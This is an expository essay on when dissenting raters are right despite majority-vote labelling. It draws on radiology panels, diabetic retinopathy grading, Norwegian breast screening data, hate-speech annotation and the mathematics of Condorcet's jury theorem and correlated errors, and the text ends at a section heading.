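# Expert dissent and correct minorities in labelling by majority vote or by model

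## What a label is, and what makes a minority correct

Developers train and test AI systems on datasets in which every item has a label. A label is the answer recorded for that item, such as "malignant" for a photograph of a mole or "relevant" for a document. The people or models that assign labels are called raters, though radiologists call them readers and eye-screening programmes call them graders. When raters disagree, the builders of a dataset usually keep the most common answer and drop the rest. Sometimes the minority was right, in which case the dataset holds a wrong answer and any system tested on it loses marks for giving the right one.

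One chest X-ray shows how this happens. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two panels of three radiologists read each of 1,100 chest images for six findings. On one image a panel split over whether the heart was enlarged: two readers answered no and one answered yes. The majority label, meaning the label most raters gave, was therefore "not enlarged", and the third reader's answer was a dissent. Had the panel stopped there, "not enlarged" would have become the reference standard for that image, which is the answer researchers treat as true when they score raters or models. (Many papers still call it "ground truth".)

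The panel then moved to adjudication, a second procedure for settling a disagreement, which in this study meant rounds of anonymous written discussion over the web. The dissenter convinced the other two by measuring the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart's shadow divided by the width of the chest.

A correct minority consists of the dissenting raters who gave the true answer, as shown by evidence that does not depend on counting votes. The definition applies to one item at a time, so a rater can be in a correct minority on one image and a mistaken one on the next. If there are more than two possible labels, the dissenters may disagree among themselves, and only those who gave the true answer qualify. They qualify whatever their reasons, even if they guessed.

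Whether the radiologist with the ruler was a correct minority of one depends on what "enlarged" means. If the label describes the picture, so that a heart counts as enlarged when its shadow takes up more than a set fraction of the chest, then the measurement shows that the dissenter was right. If the label describes the organ, the measurement is good evidence but not conclusive, and Duggan and colleagues had no cross-sectional scans to check it against. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) make the same distinction for dentistry in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*. Expert readings of an X-ray are an adequate standard for testing whether a model finds dark patches on X-rays, but a poor one for testing whether it finds disease.

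### Four sources of disagreement

Raters disagree for different reasons, so many two-to-one splits contain no correct minority. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish between disagreements caused by errors, unclear instructions, items that lack information, subjectivity, and raters who are the wrong people for the task. For the narrower question of who was right, the sources that matter are mistakes, missing information, different thresholds and different values. Of these, only a mistake always means that someone is wrong about the item.

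Duggan and colleagues describe an X-ray on which readers missed a fracture of the second right rib, then quickly accepted it when a colleague pointed it out. One of the two panels ended up marking every disputed fracture as present. A reader who overlooks a broken rib is wrong however the vote goes.

In other cases, the item may not hold enough information for anyone to decide. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of image classifier on magnified photographs of skin lesions and picked out images that all five got wrong. They showed 190 of these, along with 80 images that every classifier got right, to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience. The dermatologists matched the dataset's label on 66.2% of the easy images and 29.6% of the hard ones. Bad labels probably don't explain the gap, because tissue examination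 had confirmed 245 of the 254 hard-image labels that the team could trace. The dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose, but this accounts for only part of the gap, and Cino and colleagues don't explain the rest.

When two dermatologists label a blurred photograph of a lesion differently, at least one label is wrong, but the doctors may not have misread the photograph. "Cannot tell" would have been a better label. A dissenter whose label happens to match the biopsy is a correct minority by definition, but one match is little evidence of skill. Text can also lack the information needed to label it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post containing a reclaimed slur, which nobody can judge to be hate speech or not without knowing who wrote it.

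Raters can also see the same thing but draw the line between categories in different places. In HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social-media posts, three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked at the posts where raters split between hate speech and offensive and nobody chose normal, which made up 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test portion. For each pair of raters, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels, 73.1% scored at least 0.3, which Muhumuza and colleagues count as substantial overlap, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Raters who disagreed overlapped about as much on average as raters who agreed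 (0.586 against 0.568).

The raters seem to agree on the evidence but disagree about where offence turns into hatred. The threshold of 0.3 is fairly low, though, since two raters who each mark four words and share two of them score 0.33. A rater can also highlight the right word but miss that it was a joke. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that, with three raters per post, a two-to-one split could still come from one person misreading the post.

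A difference in thresholds does leave someone wrong if the instructions fix the threshold. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) asked retina specialists to flag eyes with fatty deposits near the centre of the retina. The protocol set the limit at one disc diameter, the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye. Some specialists had been using a limit of two, so they flagged some eyes that the protocol excluded. The panel reassessed the images after the difference was discovered. HateXplain's raters had no comparable measured limit to apply.

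The fourth source is values. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect judge whether each was sexist. Raters may agree about a crude insult but disagree about a religious prescription on women's dress. These raters had a written definition of sexism, which narrows such disagreements but doesn't end them. Majority voting gives a comment the same label whether two or all three raters call it sexist, and a model whose label matches the dissenting rater's is counted as wrong. No test could show that the minority in such a dispute is correct.

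There is no sharp line between disagreements over thresholds and disagreements over values. A rough check is to ask whether the raters would agree if the instructions named a cut-off. If so, they differed over a threshold, but if one of them would object to the cut-off itself, they differ over values.

Raters sometimes give different labels without actually disagreeing. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about reasoning over toxic comments, raters reviewed their own conflicting labels and explained why they conflicted. Before this review, they had chosen identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted that both answers were true, the figure was at least 72% for every question. They attributed most of the remaining conflicts to differing interpretations. Searching a dataset for split votes will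 therefore turn up many cases other than correct minorities, such as errors and compatible answers. Harvey and colleagues report that some managers don't check why raters disagreed. These managers treat every low-agreement item as careless work and refuse to pay the raters, even when the instructions were ambiguous or the item undecidable.

### Ways of showing that a dissenter was right

Several kinds of evidence can show that a dissenter was right, and a useful way to rank them is by how independent they are of the votes they are meant to check.

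A later outcome or a biopsy is the strongest evidence for a label, because a tumour's growth or a tissue sample under a microscope supplies facts that none of the original readers had. Tissue carries more information than a photograph of the skin, but a pathologist still has to interpret it, so a biopsy label can be wrong. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which pathologists agreed with one another at a kappa of around 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

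The next kind of evidence is a proof or a documentary record. When raters disagree, a proof that a computer can check settles whether a mathematical argument holds, and the page containing the clause settles whether a contract includes it. Within its own field, this evidence can be more conclusive than a biopsy. Its weakness is that someone still has to judge whether the statement proved, or the passage found, answers the question the raters faced.

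Below that is a review in which people answer the same question with better information. Alkhattab and Bokhary report that in human cadavers, a single digital X-ray view revealed 27% of the inflamed tooth roots that tissue sections confirmed, while cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, revealed 89%. Adding a second and third reader of the X-ray helps little when the lesion doesn't show on it. Of the 44 AI studies they examined, 34 either used a human reading of the same image the model saw as their reference standard or had a reference standard that Alkhattab and Bokhary could not determine. Krause and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, where they used fatty deposits as a stand-in for swelling at the centre of the retina. Diagnosing that swelling generally takes stereoscopic images or a cross-sectional scan.

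A larger or more senior panel is the weakest of these grades, because it is partly another vote. Its members have much the same training as the original raters and usually look at the same item. If an X-ray does not show the lesion, asking ten more dentists to examine it will probably increase the majority against the one who suspected it. A senior arbiter casts a single vote that outranks the others. Discussion can do better when it brings out something new, as it did with the heart, but then the measurement is the evidence that the dissenter was right, and the votes change because of it. Without new evidence, discussion can go either way. Duggan and colleagues had both panels discuss one X-ray on which some readers saw air trapped beside the lung. One panel concluded that the air was there and the other that it was not.

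A panel's verdict deserves more trust if someone has checked it. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, a systematic review, recommends having the panel reassess a sample of patients without seeing its first judgments, and comparing its diagnoses with what later happened to the patients. The reviewers found that studies seldom had panels reassess patients in this way. A bigger problem arises when the vote includes the party under test. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of dog and cat X-rays for treating as correct the majority opinion of the participating radiologists and the AI product being evaluated. The product's vote therefore helped determine the answer it was scored against, and a radiologist who correctly disagreed with it could be marked wrong.

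Relying on one trusted expert avoids the vote, but the expert may not be consistent. Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, work with webcam pictures of Mount Fuji, which raters sort into four classes running from a perfect view to a hidden mountain. One member of the team labelled 2,010 frames in May 2025, and the team later scored other raters against those labels. In August the same person relabelled 232 of the frames and changed the exact label on 54% of them. Most of the changes were small. Of the 161 frames that received one of the four classes both times, 89% stayed on the same side of a simpler division into good and poor views.

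The student raters matched the reference labels 49.1% of the time on the exact class and 90.2% on good versus poor, about as well as the reference rater matched their own earlier labels. A student who disagreed with the May label might match the August one, though the picture had not changed. When the reference labels change this much, it makes little sense to look for correct minorities among the four fine classes, and the good-or-poor division is a better place to look. Few projects would notice this problem. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, reported whether raters repeat their own labels.

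### Condorcet's jury theorem

Keeping the majority label still has a respectable argument behind it. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of them correct. He made two assumptions. The first is competence: each member has the same chance *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than one half. The other is independence: one member's error makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. For an odd number *n* of raters, that chance is

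$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

where *k* is the number of raters who are right. The term in tall brackets counts the ways of choosing those *k* raters from the *n*, and the sum covers every case in which more than half are right. Three raters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time, and nine such raters do so 98% of the time. Below one half the effect reverses. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%.

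The theorem covers only questions that have a correct answer whatever the voters think, so it doesn't support a majority verdict on the comment about women's dress. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) treats this condition as the central philosophical commitment of all such results. The theorem's competence assumption can also fail on deceptive items, even among raters who do well on average. Its independence assumption can fail too, because raters who look at the same image after the same training tend to err on the same items and in the same direction. But a minority can be correct even when both assumptions hold. If three independent raters are each right 80% of the time, about 96 items in every 1,000 will have one rater who is right and two who are wrong.

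## How likely a dissenter is to be right

If three independent raters are each right 80% of the time, they split two to one on 480 of every 1,000 items. The dissenter is right on 96 of these and wrong on the other 384. Someone who sees only the votes can't tell which dissents are correct, so they can say only that a dissenter has a 20% chance of being right. This equals each rater's error rate, whatever accuracy the raters share.

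### Weighing votes by accuracy

Suppose the label is either yes or no, and the two are equally likely before anyone looks at the item. A rater of accuracy *p* answers yes. This happens with probability *p* if yes is the true answer and 1 − *p* if it isn't, so by Bayes' rule the answer multiplies the odds in favour of yes by *p*/(1 − *p*). An answer of no from the same rater divides the odds by the same amount. If the raters' errors are independent, each vote contributes one such factor, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

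$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=\sum_{\text{yes votes}}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;-\sum_{\text{no votes}}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Each vote therefore has a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which depends only on that rater's accuracy, *p*. The answer with the larger total weight is more likely to be true. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that under these assumptions no other way of combining the votes is right more often.

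When raters all have the same accuracy *p*, opposing votes cancel. A split of two to one or five to four leaves one uncancelled vote for the majority, so the majority is right with probability *p* and the dissenting side with probability 1 − *p*. A lone dissenter on a panel of five is much less likely to be right. If everyone's accuracy is 0.80, the odds against the dissenter are 64 to 1.

When raters differ in accuracy, a lone dissenter can be more likely to be right than the majority. An expert with an accuracy of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1 of being right. A rater with an accuracy of 0.70 has odds of only 2.33 to 1, and two such raters who agree have combined odds of 5.44 to 1. If the expert disagrees with both, the odds are 19 to 5.44 in the expert's favour, so the expert has about a 78% chance of being right. That probability falls to 60% if a third rater with an accuracy of 0.70 joins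 the majority, and to 39% if a fourth does.

Less accurate raters can still improve a group's decisions. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five, two of accuracy 0.9 and three of 0.6. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the better members deciding alone (90%). Weighted voting reaches 92.7%, because the two better members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't. Giving everybody an equal vote reduces accuracy mainly when some raters are much more accurate than others. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* cites work on visual perception, and on breast and skin cancer diagnosis, in which pooling the decisions of raters with very unequal accuracy gave worse results than relying on the best one.

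These calculations assume that the raters' accuracies are known. Suppose the expert's accuracy of 0.95 is an estimate based on getting 19 of 20 test items right. A rater whose true accuracy is 0.85 would do at least that well about 18% of the time. Against two raters of accuracy 0.70, a dissenter of accuracy 0.85 is right only 51% of the time. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) finds that, without prior assumptions about how accurate raters are likely to be, there is no optimal rule for turning estimated accuracies into a decision. The estimates also have to come from something other than the disputed votes. An agreement score, which rates people by how often they match their peers or a model, counts every correct dissent as an error.

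A single accuracy figure can also mislead when one kind of mistake is more common than the other. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts separately and then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels that changed, 69.3% changed towards finding a contradiction. Contradictions seem to be easier to overlook than to imagine, which makes a person who reports one more credible.

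A lone dissenter can be more likely to be right than the majority when one kind of error is much rarer than the other. Suppose each of three X-ray readers finds 60% of fractures and wrongly reports one in 2% of images that have none. On an even mix of images, each reader's accuracy is 79%. Judged by that accuracy alone, a lone report of a fracture would be right 21% of the time. But the report multiplies the odds of a fracture by 0.60/0.02, or 30, while each "no fracture" divides them by only 0.98/0.40, or 2.45. Together, the three reports give odds of about 5 to 1 that the lone reader is right, or 83%. If only one image in 20 shows a fracture, the starting odds are 1 to 19 and the lone reader's chance of being right falls to 21%. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, states the rule in this more general form, with weights given by the logarithms of such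 likelihood ratios and an acceptance threshold that need not be half the total weight.

### An expert against a model

The same reasoning covers the case where a single expert rejects a model's label. With only two possible labels, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Let *e* be the expert's accuracy and *m* the model's. If their errors are independent, the expert alone is right on a share (1 − *m*)*e* of all items, and the model alone on a share *m*(1 − *e*). The chance that a dissenting expert is right is therefore

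$$P(\text{expert right}\mid\text{disagreement})=\frac{(1-m)\,e}{(1-m)\,e+m\,(1-e)}$$

An expert who is right 97% of the time will disagree with a model that is right 90% of the time on 124 items in every 1,000, and the expert will be right on 97 of those, or 78%. If the model is right 99% of the time, they will disagree on about 39 items and the expert will be right on about 10, or 25%. The expert is equally accurate in both cases, but the second model makes so few mistakes that most of the disagreements come from the expert's mistakes.

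Both percentages assume that the two accuracies hold for the kind of item in dispute. A model may score 99% on a test of mostly easy images but much lower on the rare condition the expert thinks is present. The percentages also assume that the reference standard used to measure those accuracies is more accurate than either the expert or the model. If the standard was a panel vote, an expert's 3% error rate may include cases where the expert was right and the panel wrong. With three or more possible labels, the expert and the model can disagree and both be wrong, which lowers the expert's chance of being right.

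Shared errors make the more accurate party more likely to be right when the two disagree. If both parties tend to err on hard items, they will more often be wrong together, and those items never appear as disagreements. Suppose the expert and the 90% model are both wrong on 20 items in 1,000, where independence would predict 3. The model is then wrong alone on 80 items and the expert on 10, so a dissenting expert is right 89% of the time. Against the 99% model, 5 shared errors in 1,000 would lower the expert's chance of being right from 25% to 17%.

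The formula also averages over two kinds of disagreement, and the expert's chance of being right can differ enormously between them when one label is rare. Suppose that 1% of images show cancer, and that the expert and the 90% model are each as accurate on cancers as on healthy images. In 100,000 images, the expert will label 2,770 as cancer that the model labels as healthy, and will be right on 97 of them, or 3.5%. The expert will label another 9,630 as healthy that the model labels as cancer, and will be right on 99.7% of those. Across both kinds, the expert is still right 78% of the time.

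### Raters who share a cause of error

If two raters on a panel of three always give the same label, a disagreement between them and the third is effectively one against one. When each rater is 80% accurate, the dissenter has a 50% chance of being right, compared with 20% if all three raters are independent. Similarly, an expert who is 97% accurate and contradicts three independent models, each 90% accurate, is right about 4% of the time. If the three models always give the same answer, the expert is right 78% of the time, the same as against one model.

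Raters' errors can coincide even if the raters never copy each other or meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the same evidence, concepts, methods or even noisy room can still influence them all. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence may be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Shared causes of error limit how accurate a majority can be. Suppose readers are right 85% of the time on ordinary images, but one image in 20 is deceptive, and on those each reader is right only 30% of the time. A very large panel gets almost every ordinary image right and almost every deceptive one wrong, so its error rate settles at 5%. The readers' overall accuracy is still 82%, and Condorcet's theorem would predict almost no errors from a large panel at that accuracy if the readers' errors were independent.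 On the deceptive images about 30% of the readers form a correct minority, and adding more readers of the same kind never makes them a majority.

In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) proves the general result that, as a panel grows, its chance of being wrong approaches the chance that shared circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right. If circumstances never do that, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) derive a limit for a model in which one hidden factor shifts all the voters' judgments equally on any one case, by an amount that varies from case to case. If each voter is right 80% of the time and their underlying judgments have a correlation of 0.5, their formula gives an infinitely large panel whose majority is wrong on about 12% of cases.

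Sometimes a common cause of error leaves no dissenter. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of language models that was unanimous and wrong on 4 of 198 problems. Each time, the models shared a convention or assumption, such as reporting a heat change per mole.

A single number is often used to express how much a shared cause weakens a panel. Let γ be the correlation between one rater's being right and another's, so that 0 means independence and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. With *n* raters of equal accuracy, correlation multiplies the variance of the share of correct votes by 1 + (*n* − 1)γ. An independent panel would have the same variance if its size were

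$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

which is called the effective panel size. However large *n* becomes, it never exceeds 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, a panel of 1,000 has an effective size of about 10. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.206 among the errors of ten language-model judges, for an effective size of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5.

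Hossain and colleagues warn that this number doesn't predict how often the majority is right, and doesn't mean that three or four of the judges could replace all ten. It also uses the average correlation across all pairs of judges. A panel of nine might consist of six raters from one training programme who make the same mistakes and three others who err independently, and a dissent by the three deserves more weight than the average correlation would give it. For such panels, Shapley and Grofman propose finding the best voting rule within each group of correlated voters, then treating each group as one voter weighted by its accuracy. This is a good approximation as long as the correlations between groups are small.

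### Counting shared knowledge once per voter

A majority can also be wrong when the information its raters share is true. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) showed 90 twentieth-century artworks to art professionals, most of them gallery managers, and to 20 MIT graduate students who had taken no art courses. Each person put every work into one of four price bands. The main analysis used only whether each answer was above or below $30,000.

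Both groups strongly favoured the low price bands. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals placed it there only 10% of the time. Voting made the panel less accurate than its average member, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when each voter is more often wrong than right.

Most artworks are cheap, and it was sensible for the professionals to start from that fact when they didn't recognise a picture. But when every voter does so, adding up the votes counts the same fact repeatedly. Suppose one work in ten is expensive, so the starting odds are 1 to 9, and five experts each notice something different about a picture that favours "expensive" by 4 to 1. Each expert arrives at odds of 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, so all five vote "cheap". Someone who could combine the five observations and count the rarity of expensive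 works only once would get odds of 1,024 to 9, or 99%, that the work is expensive.

In this example, each vote shows only which side of 50% the expert's estimate fell on, not the evidence behind it. Experts who vote "expensive" have usually seen something strong enough to overcome the starting odds, while a vote for "cheap" may reflect little beyond those odds. A minority that votes in the unexpected direction therefore deserves more weight than its size suggests. Prelec and colleagues' algorithm, which uses predictions of the vote to correct for shared information, lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

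The same thing could happen whenever raters label a rare category, such as an uncommon disease or an unusual contract clause. Whether it does depends on how they reach their answers. A diagnosis ordinarily takes the base rate into account, but raters told to judge only what they see and ignore rarity would not factor it into each vote.

### When unanimity is a warning

If a common cause can produce agreement, complete agreement might itself be suspicious. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) apply this idea to a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments with staged crimes, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time. They put the chance of picking an innocent suspect at about 13%, assuming that mistaken witnesses choose at random among six people. They then add a hidden failure that occurs in 1% of line-ups and leads witnesses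 to pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

If the odds of guilt start out even, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to its peak of about 94%. It falls to about 59% after ten unanimous identifications and to 52% after thirteen. Fair line-ups seldom produce so many identifications in a row, even when the suspect is guilty, so a long run is mostly evidence that the line-up was biased. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, the probability peaks at five witnesses.

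A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, objects that the paper contains no data on actual line-ups and that its conclusion probably relies on assuming witnesses are independent. The objection is fair as far as real line-ups go. The model allows a line-up to be only fair or badly biased, and treats witnesses as independent within each condition. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that a range of milder biases would change the result, depending on how common each was. One commenter adds that witnesses can agree without anyone having done anything wrong, since they may all be responding to one striking feature of the suspect.

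Unanimity should lower confidence only if agreement is more likely when the process has failed than when it is working normally, and if votes from a failed process carry little or no information. In the line-up model, each further identification multiplies the odds of bias by at least 0.90/0.52, or about 1.7. If witnesses identified a guilty suspect 95% of the time in a fair line-up, agreement would be slightly less likely in a biased line-up than in a fair one, and more agreement would keep raising confidence.

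Panels that label data are usually small, and expert raters are usually right more than 52% of the time, so further agreement should rarely lower confidence in a label. A hidden failure still limits how much agreement can raise it. Suppose three raters are each 95% accurate, but on 1% of items something makes them all give the same answer whatever the truth. With two equally likely labels, that shared answer is right half the time. Their unanimous label is then right about 99.4% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors were independent.

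Even in the line-up model, confidence falls towards 50% but not below it, so a unanimous panel is never a reason to prefer the opposite answer. Unanimity can favour the opposite answer only when errors follow a quite unusual pattern. Shapley and Grofman give an example in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, the other two are usually right, and nobody knows which is which. If all three agree, all three must be wrong. Li and Hai describe a weaker but more plausible effect in committees that approve or reject proposals. If members' judgments are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than approval with some dissent.

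Larger majorities are ordinarily more likely to be right. Prelec and colleagues simulated many yes-or-no questions with randomly chosen levels of evidence, and found that a majority of 90% was right about 90% of the time, while a majority of 55% did little better than chance. Too much unanimity across a whole dataset is a more useful warning sign than one unanimous vote. Three independent raters who are each right 80% of the time should all agree on about 52% of items. If they agree on 95%, either the items are easier than expected or the raters are relying on something in common, possibly each other.

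### When an improbable dissent is worth checking

A dissent can deserve a second look even if it is probably wrong. Let *c* be the loss from running a further test that would settle the question, and *L* the loss from leaving a wrong label in place. The test is worth running when the dissenter's chance of being right is greater than *c*/*L*. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as doing another scan, the threshold is 1%. Aksu gives the equivalent rule for a system that may decline to answer, which is that it should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds one minus the ratio of the loss from declining to the loss from an error.

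When the expert saw cancer and the 90% model predicted none, the expert was right only 3.5% of the time. Following up all 2,770 such dissents would find 97 cancers, or one for every 29 follow-ups. That is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than 29 times as bad as doing a follow-up, which may well be true in cancer screening. Far more often, the expert saw no cancer where the model predicted it. These dissents are nearly always right, but heeding them mostly avoids unnecessary tests.

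A voting rule can also account for the harm each kind of error would do. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich note that the best rule for a committee depends on its members' accuracies, how likely each answer was to begin with, and the consequences of the two possible errors. If a wrong approval is more harmful, the committee should require more than a bare majority to approve, which in effect gives dissenters a veto. If a wrong rejection is more harmful, one or two approvals may be enough.

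Li and Hai compared ways of setting a committee's voting threshold, using 174,384 votes by 28 language models on tasks such as checking claims against evidence and reviewing code. They chose each committee's threshold on half of the items and measured its losses on the other half, using a range of weights for the two kinds of error. Simple majority voting gave an average loss of 60.25. Setting the threshold from these weights and each model's error rate, assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50, and also accounting for correlated errors reduced it to 50.77. In these tests, about four-fifths of the improvement came from replacing the fixed majority threshold, and the rest came from modelling the correlations.

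The cost of checking a dissent can also justify leaving it alone. In a training set of a million comments, where one wrong label does little harm, a 20% chance that the dissenter is right may not justify paying for another reading. A check is worthwhile only if it can bring new evidence, and another reading of the same X-ray often can't.

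## Dissenting readers of medical images, checked against later evidence

Medicine is a good place to look for correct minorities because patients return, and later findings can show which reader was right. If two radiologists disagree about a shadow, it may later turn out to be a tumour or to be harmless. In diabetic eye disease, the check is fairly weak, because specialists took a second, longer look at the same photographs. In breast screening, researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of women to see who developed cancer.

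### A panel that revised its own majority

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade retinal photographs for the condition on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, the stage at which new vessels grow. The specialists first worked alone, then met to discuss every image they disagreed on until they settled on one grade. The agreed grades became the reference standard for 1,813 images.

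By that standard, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. The specialists, grading independently, had caught 185 of them (88.1%) by majority vote. The other 25 (11.9%) were found only in the discussion, and the majority had seen no disease at all in 22 of these. Voting had still helped, since individual specialists caught 74.4% to 82.1%.

When the majority was wrong, it usually graded the disease too mildly. Adjudication changed the majority's grade on 113 images, and 97 of those changes were to a more severe grade. Each specialist reported moderate or worse disease on less than 1% of the images without it.

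Krause and colleagues don't count the cases in which a lone specialist had the right grade from the start and persuaded the others. The panel reviewed only images on which its members had disagreed, so in most of the 25 cases a specialist had probably seen more disease than the majority did. That specialist may still have answered "mild" for an eye that the panel later called moderate. A rough estimate from the specialists' individual error rates, assuming independent errors, is that one specialist would report moderate or worse disease against the other two on about 62 images and be right on about 25 of them, or 41%.

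The study did not compare the consensus with another kind of scan or with what happened to the patients' sight, so a persuasive specialist could have talked two colleagues out of a correct grade undetected. Unanimous mistakes could also have gone unnoticed. If all three specialists missed the disease in an image and agreed on everything else, they never discussed the image, and it remains labelled healthy in the dataset.

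Three ophthalmologists, less specialised than the first group, graded the same images, and their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them. A retina specialist assigned a likely cause to each difference. Missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls, accounted for 69 (36%), and in 63 of those the ophthalmologists' grade was too low. Artifacts, such as a speck of dust that looks like a lesion, accounted for 39 (20%), and most of those made the grade too high. In another 30 (16%), the two groups disagreed on whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed, a distinction that can determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate.

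A dissenter can win arguments like these with evidence, by pointing to a microaneurysm or by checking whether a suspected speck of dust also appears in other photographs. But some of the specialists' disagreements were about thresholds. They found that the standard definitions didn't clearly separate moderate from severe disease in some eyes, and they agreed on more precise ones as they went. A specialist whose grade fitted the refined definition hadn't necessarily seen anything the others missed.

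The choice of standard also changed how much higher-resolution images appeared to help the model detect mild or worse disease. The gain was slight when the team scored the model against the specialists' majority, but against the consensus, the model's AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one.) A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less of a low-resolution image, and the majority had graded 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy. Scoring against the majority therefore probably counted some correct detections of these lesions as errors.

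### Two readers and a meeting

In breast screening, later diagnoses provide a stronger check. BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two years. Two radiologists separately score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gives a score of 2 or more, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or dismiss the case. A third radiologist joins if the two can't agree.

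Two readers who disagree are tied, so neither is in a minority yet. The reader who saw something suspicious becomes an overruled minority only if the meeting dismisses the case. A score of 2 means "probably benign", so that reader may not have thought the woman had cancer, only that somebody should look again.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women for two years after a screening. The two readers had disagreed about 35,818 of them. After consensus meetings, 8,810 of these women were recalled, and tests found cancer in 697. These made up 23% of the 3,024 cancers found by screening, and in each case one reader had scored the images as normal. Recalling only women whom both readers found suspicious would have missed all 697 cancers at that visit.

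These 697 cases show that a lone suspicion is sometimes right, but the meeting sided with the suspicious reader in all of them. Correct dissent in the other direction was far more common. In the remaining 8,113 recalls after a split, the tests found no cancer, so the meeting had overruled a reader who was right to score the mammogram as normal.

The meetings dismissed 30,242 cases, and in 27,008 of these only one reader had been suspicious. To find out which dismissals might have been mistakes, Martiniussen and colleagues looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between scheduled screenings. Of the 911 interval cancers, 117 were in women whose cases a meeting had dismissed. Only one reader had been suspicious in 97 of those 117 cases, and both readers had been in the other 20.

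The 117 make up 12.8% of the interval cancers but only 0.4% of the dismissals. The next round of screening found cancer in another 277 women with dismissed cases, which brings the total to 394, or 1.3% of the dismissals. The true figure is probably a little higher, because not every woman had a next screening.

The meetings seem to have been fairly good at judging which suspicions raised by only one reader were likely to be cancer. Tests found cancer in 7.9% of the split cases they recalled, while cancer later appeared in 1.3% of the split cases they dismissed. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the meetings did, because tests could find a small tumour in a recalled woman at once, whereas a dismissed woman's tumour was counted only if it was detected before or at her next mammogram. The cancers that only one reader had noticed tended to be at an earlier stage. A quarter of them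 were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and their median diameter was 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for cancers that both readers had noticed.

Martiniussen and colleagues suggest that women might have an extra screening after one year if only one reader suspected cancer and a meeting dismissed the suspicion. Cancer was later diagnosed after 340 of the 27,008 dismissed suspicions, so there would be about 79 extra screenings for each woman later diagnosed. Some of those tumours would not yet be detectable after a year. More screenings would also mean more false alarms and more work for radiologists.

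### What the odds ratio measures

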